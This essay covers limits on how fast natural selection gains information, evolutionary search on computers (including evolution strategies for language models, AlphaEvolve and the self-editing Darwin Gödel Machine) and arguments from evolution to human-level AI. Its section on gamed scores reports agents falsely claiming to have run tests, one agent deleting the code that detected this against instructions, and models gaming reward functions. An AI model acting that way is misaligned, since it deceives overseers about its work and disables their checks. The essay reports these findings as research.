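Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, estimated L at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He calculated that animals had gained about 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) since the start of the Cambrian period, which he dated to 500 million years ago. His estimate of L depends on Haldane's figure of one gene replacement every 300 generations, and on Kimura's hypothesis that mutation rates evolve to keep the total burden of selection low. The figure of 0.29 bits is therefore a guess at the typical rate, not a maximum.

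In 1995, the theoretical biologist Robert Worden proposed a maximum rate at which a species can gain information through selection. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates it as about log₂(n/2) bits per generation over the long run, where n is the average number of offspring per couple. With four offspring, two must die or fail to breed for the population to stay the same size, so selection can choose one half over the other, which is one bit. With sixteen offspring, the limit is three bits. All the traits under selection, from the immune system to the brain, share this limit, and most species should fall well short of it because many deaths are accidents. Worden counts only information that shows up in the organism's traits. For example, a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed has gained one bit.

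David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist, reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, it gains on the order of √G bits, which is 10,000 for a genome of 100 million sites.

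The gain comes from variation between individuals. If the 100 million sites start out random, the number of good ones has a standard deviation of 5,000, and removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 4,000. Recombination then reshuffles the survivors' genes, so the next generation varies nearly as much and selection can raise the average again. Wei Dai gave a smaller example when discussing MacKay's result with Yudkowsky. Two parents each have 100 good and 100 bad variants. They have four children, two with 110 good variants and two with 90. If the worse two die, the survivors each have ten fewer bad variants than their parents.

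Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a bit. A gain of 4,000 good sites out of 100 million raises the proportion of good sites from 50% to 50.004%, which leaves the genome hardly distinguishable from a random one. The whole gain is about half a bit by the standard formula of information theory. However, the information grows with the square of the proportion's distance from 50%. After ten generations MacKay's population would have gained about 30 bits, three times what one bit per generation allows. Counting bits more strictly therefore doesn't remove the conflict.

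### Do genes add up?

Worden replied to MacKay in 2022, six years after MacKay's death. He conceded that his own 1995 proof was not rigorous and that both results depend on the choice of model, but he called MacKay's assumption of additive fitness absurd. Proteins work only if they fold correctly, and nobody can improve the folding by flipping DNA letters one at a time in any order. A chain of chemical reactions needs all its enzymes. Worden argued that fitness is at least a product of many terms, so fitness is zero if any term is zero.

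MacKay's result mostly holds when advantages multiply instead of adding. His model only needs to rank individuals, and multiplying many small independent advantages ranks them in the same order as adding equal ones. Hledík and colleagues multiplied advantages in their simulation, and selection still worked on a thousand sites at once. The result is weakened when lacking one part makes the others useless, because this multiplies their value by zero.

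In Worden's own example, a hypothetical new sense organ takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in a trillion, so he splits the organ into ten stages of four bits, each adding 2% to fitness. At each stage, about one individual in 16 has the right combination by chance, and its descendants need about 130 generations to make up half the population. The ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. This rate is low because Worden assumes that each stage has to wait for the one before. He could think of no way for sex to make a fitter type take over faster, but if the stages didn't depend on one another, they could spread together and sex would combine them, so all ten would take closer to 130 generations.

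Some traits depend on many genes with small effects, and MacKay's model is a reasonable sketch of these. Hledík and colleagues note that studies comparing the DNA of many people commonly find such traits. Other traits, such as organs whose parts are useless until earlier parts are in place, are closer to Worden's model. Watkins similarly argues in *Precision of adaptation* that sexual evolution can take in information much faster than asexual evolution, but only if the information is spread over many genes.

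MacKay's population also starts with half of its sites already good. Worden is right that in a real species many of the good variants have to arise first, which slows evolution further.

Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts a population away from what mutation and chance would have produced on their own. Their result is

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

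where N is the population size and C measures how much individuals differ in fitness. C is zero if everyone can expect equally many offspring. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction, and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents.

The surprising factor of N makes this limit far higher than the earlier ones. Suppose only the single carrier of a new variant is allowed to reproduce. The variant takes over in one generation, but the population gains only one bit per unit of C. Kimura and Worden got similarly strict limits because they left chance out of their calculations. When selection is weak, random fluctuations cause most of a variant's movement towards fixation or loss, and selection only has to change the odds. It can then gain up to N bits per unit of C.

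With an effective population of 10,000, k = 2 and a modest C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a species could specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations, and could gain the 100 million bits that Kimura estimated had accumulated over 500 million years in only about 170,000 generations. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that species gained information this fast, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. Nobody knows how close real species come to the limit.

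So the claim that evolution can gain only about one bit of information per generation does not always hold. It may still be roughly right for complex organs, depending on how many of their parts had to evolve one after another.

### The 25-megabyte bound

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) used the stricter limit to try to calculate how much useful information a genome can hold. He argued that copying errors keep damaging useful genes, so to maintain that information, selection has to remove the damage as fast as it appears.

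Yudkowsky started from the principle that each new harmful mutation eventually causes one death, however mild it is, which biologists sum up as "one mutation, one death". A severe mutation kills its first carrier, while one that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death. Every useful DNA base therefore needs about the same amount of selection to protect it. Yudkowsky put the selection available to mammals at about one bit per generation, and the error rate at one in 100 million per base. He concluded that selection could protect at most 100 million bases, which is 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

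Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his argument. With an error rate of one in ten, one bit of selection maintained about 20 bits of information, but his argument allowed only ten. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information that selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the error rate. Yudkowsky added a warning to his essay and asked readers not to cite the calculation.

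A summary on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, explains the flaw in Yudkowsky's argument. One death can remove many harmful mutations, because the individuals that die tend to be those carrying the most. Suppose individuals carry M harmful mutations on average. The number varies between them by about √M, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √M. Selection can therefore remove about √M new mutations per genome in every generation, rather than about one, as Yudkowsky argued. For an error rate of one in 100 million, this raises the limit from 10^8 bases to around 10^16, over three million times the size of the human genome. The calculation assumes that mating is random and that the least fit always die, so real limits must be lower, but Yudkowsky's argument no longer supports a limit of 25 megabytes.

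Something like the old bound still holds for organisms that don't recombine. According to Hledík and colleagues, Watkins showed that the amount of information these organisms can maintain rises only in inverse proportion to the error rate, however strong the selection.

Yudkowsky may also be roughly right that human genes contain surprisingly little information, even though his argument for it was wrong. Hledík (2024) notes in *Genetic information and biological optimization* that the human genome has only 20,000 to 25,000 protein-coding genes, and that most of the rest seems to be junk. Less than 15% of the genome shows detectable selection. At two bits per base, that part could hold at most about 110 megabytes, and it probably holds much less, since many bases can change without affecting anything. But many sites under selection too weak to detect might together hold a considerable amount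 of information.

Yudkowsky withdrew only his calculation. He still thought that a rate of around one bit per generation fitted the historical record, since nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. That is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is compatible with everything above, because a proof that evolution could go faster under good conditions doesn't show that it did.

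### Is "slow algorithm" the wrong description?

Some people object to treating evolution as an algorithm, because an engineer can replace a poor algorithm with a better one, whereas evolution is a physical process that goes on wherever things copy themselves with variations. A commenter on *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* complained that the calculation treats each species separately, although evolution also acts on genes, chromosomes and whole ecosystems. On this view, a formula for one gene in one population describes only a small part of what evolution does.

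The objection is right about the formulas. For example, they treat the mutation rate as fixed, though mutation rates evolve. They also assume that genes pass only from parent to offspring, but bacteria can take up genes from their surroundings. A bacterium may acquire in one step a gene that took another lineage millions of years to evolve.

Selection at more levels doesn't make evolution much faster at building inherited designs, though. Selection among species is slower than selection among individuals, because there are fewer species and they turn over less often. If a species lasts a million years, this kind of selection has had about 500 rounds since the Cambrian. Selection inside the body can be very fast, and antibody-producing cells improve within days, but those improvements die with the animal. Evolution also happens in many species at once, but most of what one species gains never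 reaches the others.

The fossil record provides a more direct check, because it already reflects the effects of every level, including any the formulas leave out. Animals took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first complex eyes to human brains, and a better theory of evolution wouldn't change that.

A broader version of the objection counts human culture and technology as part of evolution. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* criticises both Worden and MacKay for leaving out cultural inheritance and genetic engineering, and for not considering choosy mating, which could speed evolution up. The point about choosy mating is fair, since it is still selection without foresight. Culture and engineering are different, because people pass on what they have learned within a lifetime and choose changes for their expected results. Evolution is now very fast if it includes them, but it then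 also includes foresight, whose effect the comparison was meant to measure.

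## What blind and partly blind search has achieved on computers

Computers make it easier to isolate what foresight adds, because a programmer can keep the problem fixed and change only how the search chooses its next attempt. Generations are also much shorter, since a computer can often create and test a candidate in under a second. Engineers have used evolutionary algorithms since the 1960s. These programs vary a set of candidate solutions, score them, and keep the better ones for the next round.

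### Circuits, antennas and a verdict

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson allowed it 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock, which an engineer would normally want for measuring time. He started with 50 random wirings, tested each one on the real chip, and bred the next 50 from those that did best. After around 5,000 generations, which took two or three weeks, the circuit worked almost perfectly.

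A few cells in the circuit had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked badly when Thompson disabled them, presumably because they affected their neighbours through electrical side effects that a designer would try to suppress. The circuit also performed worse on another part of the same chip, or outside the temperature range in which it had evolved, since the score had not rewarded working in other conditions.

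In 2006, NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites carried an antenna designed by an evolutionary program. The program varied the shape of a bent wire, and a simulator scored how well each shape would transmit. The best-scoring shape looked like a mangled paper clip. When NASA changed the planned orbit during development, the engineers changed the scoring criteria, ran the search again and had a new prototype in about a month.

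Yudkowsky was not impressed by results of this kind. In the comments on *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he granted that evolutionary algorithms can match people at adjusting a single shape to meet a few dozen criteria, which describes the antenna fairly well. He also thought they were acceptable at writing programs of a few dozen lines with a clear test of success. At anything larger, he wrote, they "suck like a vacuum cleaner", because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the design. Another commenter remembered a fellow student who tried something like Thompson's experiment and spent half a semester evolving a circuit that passed seven bits, unchanged, from seven inputs to seven outputs. A third replied that a dumb method may still be worth using if each trial takes few enough resources.

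### The price of not knowing the slope

Training a neural network blindly can take a lot of computation. Suppose a network has n parameters, and someone can only run it and read off its score. To estimate the slope of the score, they can nudge one parameter, run the network again, note the change in score and put the parameter back. Doing this for every parameter takes n + 1 runs for one step of training.

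Gradient descent gets the same information from backpropagation, which starts from the error and works backwards through the network's layers, reusing what it calculated for later layers when it reaches earlier ones. Finding all n slopes this way takes roughly as much computation as three runs, however large n is. If a network has a billion parameters and a run takes one second, backpropagation needs about three seconds, compared with about 32 years for nudging the parameters one at a time.

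A blind search could skip the measurements and simply try a random direction. The trouble is that in a space with many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the best one. If each of the n entries of a random change has a typical size of 1, the whole change has a length of about √n, by Pythagoras. Its component along any particular direction, including the steepest one, has a typical size of only 1. So

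typical alignment with the best direction ≈ 1/√n

In a model with a billion parameters, a random direction is typically within about 0.002 degrees of perpendicular to the best direction. A small step in a random direction therefore typically changes the score by about 1/32,000 as much as a step of the same length in the best direction, and half the time it makes the score worse.

Trying more directions and keeping the best one helps very little. *Hyper-ES* (2026) points out that populations grow far more slowly than the number of dimensions, so some variants can score higher than others without any of them lying close to the best direction. With a billion parameters, even the best aligned of a trillion random directions would be about 89.99 degrees off. Combining N trials, with more weight on those that scored well, works better because their uphill parts add together while the rest partly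 cancels. The alignment then rises to about √(N/n), where n is the number of parameters, but reaching even 10% with a billion parameters takes ten million trials.

The underlying problem is that one score has to guide a huge number of choices. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on gwern.net, compares this to running a business when the only feedback is whether the business goes bankrupt. The essay argues that with millions of decisions behind a single outcome, the only general method is to let many companies behave differently and see which habits are common among the survivors. This works but is slow and extremely wasteful.

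### Thirty random copies of a language model

Evolution strategies are a type of evolutionary algorithm that makes small random changes to a list of numbers. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to adjust every parameter of large language models with up to eight billion parameters, a task that should be hopeless for blind search by the reasoning above. They needed only 30 variants per round. Earlier work had succeeded only on networks with up to a few million parameters, and usually used thousands of variants per round.

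They started with models that had already learned from large amounts of text, and repeated four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the current model and add a small random number to every parameter of each copy.
2. Give all the copies the same problems and score their answers.
3. Work out how far each copy's score is above or below the average of the 30.
4. Move the model's parameters towards those of the better copies and away from those of the worse ones, in proportion to these differences.

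The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning. In both, the model produces many answers, and backpropagation calculates how to make the successful ones more likely. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, and for GRPO it shows the better of two settings.

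| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
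| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Every method evaluated the same number of training examples, and evolution strategies usually needed fewer than a fifth of them to match reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't seem to favour evolution strategies unfairly, since Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run but used the same settings for every evolution strategies run.

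Later comparisons are less one-sided. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, found a way to test many more variants at once. With the same hardware and time, their method took a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% on Countdown, against 23% for GRPO. It also raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 13% to 30% on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. But in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GRPO did slightly better on four benchmarks that the model had not trained on. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9% before tuning, 44.0% after evolution strategies and 45.6% after GRPO. Given 32 tries per problem, all three versions solved between 89% and 90%, with the untuned model very slightly ahead. So evolution strategies seem to be roughly as good as reinforcement learning for this kind of tuning,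 even though they never calculate a slope.

### Why so few copies are enough

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that for most of training, practically every randomly altered copy did worse than the model it came from, yet the model kept improving. A search that accepted only better variants would have stopped.

Their explanation is partly geometric. Random changes to billions of parameters all have almost exactly the same length, so the copies end up almost equally far from the original model. Moving that far in nearly any direction does damage, and it does about the same amount to each copy. Subtracting the average score removes this shared damage and leaves a faint signal about which directions improve the score. The method then takes a combined step that, with Dailey and colleagues' settings, is only about a tenth as long as the changes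 to the copies. Damage grows with roughly the square of the distance, so the step does about 1% of the damage done to each copy, and a slight improvement outweighs it.

Shorter random changes would produce copies that beat the original, but Dailey and colleagues found that training then went much worse. Small changes in a model's parameters make its score jump around unpredictably, and with short changes this noise hides the slope. They also found that following only the best of the 30 copies, with a suitably short step, worked clearly less well than combining all 30, though it did work. The poor copies help by showing which directions to avoid. Failures contribute less in natural selection, because an organism that dies can't push the next generation's genes in the opposite direction.

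The combined step is still almost entirely sideways. With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the model moves about √(7,000,000,000 / 30), or 15,000, units in irrelevant directions for every unit uphill, as the alignment formula predicts. Progress is still possible because sideways movement does these models very little harm. Once there are enough copies to keep that harm small, adding more gains almost nothing. In Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, this happened at around 30 copies.

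Nobody has fully explained why the models tolerate so much random movement. Qiu and colleagues suspected a connection with an older result. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that tuning a pretrained model within a small number of dimensions can work as well as tuning all of its parameters. If only a few dimensions matter for a task, the search is much easier than the number of parameters suggests.

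Thirty may not be the minimum either. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with two copies after they stopped rescaling the scores. With two copies, the usual rescaling produces the same full-sized update however small the difference between their scores. They conclude that this rescaling caused some failures of very small populations, but they don't claim that two copies are always enough.

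### What pretraining had already done

All these models had been through pretraining, in which gradient descent adjusts a network to predict enormous amounts of text. Blind search looks far less impressive without pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch using evolution strategies, with populations of two to 1,048,576. The population of two did much worse than the larger ones. The largest reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions that they trained with backpropagation, but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two error figures aren't directly comparable, because the networks had different designs and the gradient-trained one used a basic form of gradient descent, but the gap in GPU-hours is too large for these differences to explain.

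Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, dropped cumulative selection altogether. They made up to 5,000 random variants of a pretrained model, kept the 50 that scored best on some training problems, and combined those 50 variants' answers to each new problem by vote. In most of their tests, this did as well as PPO, GRPO or evolution strategies with the same training computation. Because the variants can be tested in parallel, 200 processors could tune a seven-billion-parameter model to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes. The same method achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining, whatever their size. It also failed on a pretrained model with 0.1 billion parameters, and began to work well at about 1.5 billion.

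Gan and Isola suggest that large pretrained models are surrounded by "thickets" of variants that specialise in different tasks, so a random guess has a good chance of hitting one. Some of the improvement is superficial, though. When they broke down a three-billion-parameter model's improvement on school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points came from putting correct answers into the format that the scoring program expected, and 12.3 came from solving problems that the original model got wrong.

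Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, doubt that the search has to find better models. They left the parameters unchanged and added a random bias to the model's preferences among possible next words. On most reasoning tasks this worked at least as well as changing the parameters, which suggests that the benefit comes from generating varied answers, selecting among their sources, and voting. However, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test without voting. For each of 18 models, the researchers made 300 random variants, picked the best 20 and tested them on new mathematics problems. For 12 of the 18 models, some of the 20 still beat the original. On average, about a fifth of the selected variants did, so luck explains most of their apparent superiority but probably not all of it.

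Either way, gradient descent had already moved the network from a region where useful variants are astronomically rare to one where a few thousand guesses can find them. *Hyper-ES* deliberately narrows the search with gradient methods, which first find some promising directions, and then uses evolution strategies to search only among combinations of those.

### Language models as the source of variation

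Random changes to a working computer program almost always break it, and Yudkowsky's verdict was largely about this problem. A language model trained on a lot of code can generate changes that usually run and often make sense. Combining the model with a program that scores each change gives an evolutionary algorithm whose mutations are much less blind.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, used a language model to improve short mathematical programs. A person wrote most of a program, left one function for the search to improve, and supplied a way to score the output. FunSearch repeatedly gave the model some of the best versions so far, prompted it for a better one, ran the result and stored it if it worked. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. The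 largest set mathematicians had found had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that produces a set of 512.

Its successor, AlphaEvolve, extended the approach to whole files of code. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes it as combining evolutionary computation with code generation by language models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt for a language model, which proposes changes. AlphaEvolve then compiles and scores the new programs and adds the best correct ones to the database. To avoid filling the database with near-copies of one program, it can keep separate populations or save the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

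FunSearch typically evolved 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of proposals from its language model. According to DeepMind, AlphaEvolve could evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of proposals. AlphaEvolve had better language models and more information in its prompts, so this uncontrolled comparison gives only a rough idea of how many trials better mutations can save.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 grids of complex numbers. The obvious method uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48, and it improved the best known result for 14 matrix multiplication problems in all, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. The computer scientist Ernest Davis counts thirteen other mathematical problems on which it succeeded,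 compared with four for FunSearch. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve wrote recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The Decoder reports that AlphaEvolve also cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, a small, early case of AI speeding up AI development.

Researchers outside Google soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Other successors make the search even less blind. ShinkaEvolve rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones, GEPA has a language model write down lessons from previous attempts, and EvoX revises its own search strategy during a run.

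### How much of the credit belongs to selection?

A system like this could succeed because the language model can already produce good solutions, because selection builds on small gains, or both. DeepMind used matrix multiplication and a geometry problem about packing spheres to test versions of AlphaEvolve with parts removed. Results got worse when every prompt started from the initial program instead of an evolved one, which removes cumulative selection. They also got worse with only a small language model, or without detailed background in the prompt. So selection and the quality of the language model's proposals both mattered, at least on those two problems.

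The elaborate parts of these systems may matter much less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that simple methods do about as well as sophisticated ones in several domains, and that some apparent gains from a new search method come from expert knowledge that researchers put into the prompt.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. They picked 36 cases where a run had found a new best program, and in each case gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored 76% as high as the original. So the particular program was partly luck, but much of the score was repeatable. The prompts contained programs selected in earlier rounds,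 so this doesn't show that the language model could have reached these scores without selection.

Much of the later progress came from adjusting numbers. Changing numerical settings was the most common kind of edit, although edits that added an outside software library, made the code more efficient or changed its structure were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues then took intermediate programs from mathematics runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard method that tests 24 combinations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. On one geometry problem, the evolutionary run scored 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program from the same run gave 0.886.

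They also found that the systems wasted a lot of effort. About 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew as the runs went on. The best program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that didn't contribute to it. These systems have better mutations than nature does, but they still make poor use of their own history, whereas a human programmer would remember what they had tried ten minutes earlier.

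Yudkowsky's verdict holds up fairly well for blind mutation of code. None of the results in this section show random edits building large programs. Evolution strategies do handle billions of parameters, far more than he thought possible, but they adjust models that gradient descent has already trained. His verdict fails for searches in which a language model proposes the changes. AlphaEvolve works on hundreds of lines of code, using the same basic loop of variation, scoring and selection that he criticised.

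### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, applies this kind of search to its own code. It is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely available in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

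It keeps an archive of agents, which starts with just one. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, usually favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and generating several solutions before choosing one.

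The researchers also ran two restricted versions. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so later agents could not use their improvements to make further improvements. In the other, each round built on the latest agent instead of choosing from the archive. Both finished with lower scores. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a search that kept only the current best would have discarded them. The archive seems to help because it keeps such agents, which can have better descendants, as a few damaged lineages did in Avida.

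Each test of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes a long time, and a run on SWE-bench lasted about two weeks. The run more than doubled the score with 80 proposals from a capable language model, where 80 random mutations would have achieved nothing. The system improved the software around the language model but not the model itself, so the experiment shows a feedback loop in only one part of an AI system. It doesn't show how far such a loop could go if it also improved the model that makes the proposals.

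### When the score can be gamed

All these methods need a score that is quick to calculate and hard to satisfy without solving the real problem. The longer each score takes, the fewer attempts a search can make. A scheduling rule can go through many simulated tests in a day, while a new drug may need years of trials. If the score is unreliable, a better search gives worse results, because it is more likely to find solutions that score well without solving the problem.

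Natural selection acts on how many descendants an animal actually leaves, which the animal can't fake even if it can deceive a predator or a mate. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes death and bankruptcy as slow but accurate tests that keep faster, more easily misled processes in check, such as learning in an animal's brain or planning in a company. Search on a computer is fast largely because it replaces the slow test with a quick substitute, which can give the wrong result.

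When Qiu and colleagues rewarded models for brief answers, scoring only length, some models trained with GRPO learned to game the score by replying with a few meaningless symbols. A penalty for straying too far from the original model prevented this. Evolution strategies didn't produce the problem even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because the method rewards regions of good models rather than single points, and a trick that works for one exact set of parameters tends to fail for its neighbours. This explanation is plausible, but one task is weak evidence that evolution strategies resist gaming in general.

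In the programming contests that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the systems could see their scores on public tests but not on the private tests that decided the ranking. Two of the four systems did well on the public tests at the expense of the private ones on at least 30% of problems. On one problem, a system called OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score rose.

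The Darwin Gödel Machine was a more worrying example. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had never run, so the researchers set up a search that rewarded agents for not doing this. They used special markers in the agents' records to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the underlying problem, by removing the code that produced the markers, although it had been instructed not to.

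Mathematics and computer science suit these methods because a correct answer is often much easier to check than to find. Even in these fields, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that a result needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who can certify it. When AlphaEvolve suggested removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit on one of Google's chips, the new circuit also had to pass verification.

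Writing a good scoring function can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve on their own problems, and found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints they had forgotten to state and which rewards would lead to valid solutions. The search depended on their foresight, which a count of the programs AlphaEvolve tried doesn't include.

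## Whether evolution's success shows that engineers can build human-level AI

In every computer search so far, people chose the problem and the score, and often the starting point too. Natural selection had no such help and still produced human intelligence. Moravec argued in 1976 that engineers should therefore be able to produce it as well. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises:

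1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

Chalmers argues from two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human within centuries. If both premises are true, such a machine will exist within centuries unless something like a war or a deliberate decision prevents it. He believes the second premise because evolution had no forethought, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster.

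One objection is that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers deals with this by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky has to reject (1) instead of (2). This makes the argument tidier but doesn't establish how lucky evolution was.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument that evolution's success shows engineers can build human-level AI. The argument from problem difficulty is that if a blind process could find intelligence, finding it can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably manage it with whatever methods they choose. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that once computers are fast enough to repeat all the relevant selection in human ancestry, people could run an evolutionary algorithm on them and get human-level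 intelligence again, even if nobody understood the result.

Both versions assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that it would evolve on most planets with life. The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that engineers are good enough at design, and the argument from evolutionary algorithms assumes that there is enough computing power to run them.

### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

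Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities that are hard to tell apart. Small improvements may lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains, so that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Or workable designs may be so rare that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This observation selection effect is like trying to estimate the odds of winning a lottery by surveying only the winners.

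The effect is this strong only if the universe is large enough for the unlikely event to happen somewhere. The observable universe has far fewer than 10^1000 planets, so if nothing existed beyond it, the existence of even one intelligent species would be strong evidence that the odds are not that long. But some cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite, or so large that almost anything possible happens somewhere.

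Two principles for reasoning about such cases dominate the debate:

- The self-sampling assumption: observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings.
- The self-indication assumption: given that they exist, observers should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal.

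Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in their own room, numbered from one. Someone who uses only the self-sampling assumption thinks heads and tails equally likely at first. If they then learn that their room number is ten or lower, they should think heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would see such a number after heads but only 1% of people would after tails. Someone who also accepts the self-indication assumption starts out thinking tails 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that their room number is ten or lower brings them back to even odds.

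Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence either way, because all intelligent beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet. Under the self-indication assumption, the possibility that intelligence evolves easily becomes 10^1000 times as likely as the possibility that it is hard to evolve, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers. But humans appeared late in Earth's history and see no sign of aliens, so intelligence probably isn't extremely easy to evolve. Still, no realistic amount of biological evidence could outweigh a factor of 10^1000.

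It is odd to settle a question about biology without looking at any biology. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, discuss this as the "presumptuous philosopher" problem and propose a method that avoids it. Suppose a hypothesis implies N observers, each with a tiny chance ε of having exactly the memories of a particular person, Alice. The chance that Alice exists is then about Nε, and the chance that a random pick from the N observers would be Alice is 1/N. So

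chance that Alice exists and is picked ≈ Nε × 1/N = ε

N cancels out, so Alice's existence doesn't by itself favour a crowded universe over a nearly empty one. Philosophers haven't agreed on a method, but the biological evidence matters under both this one and self-sampling.

### Intelligence in other branches of life

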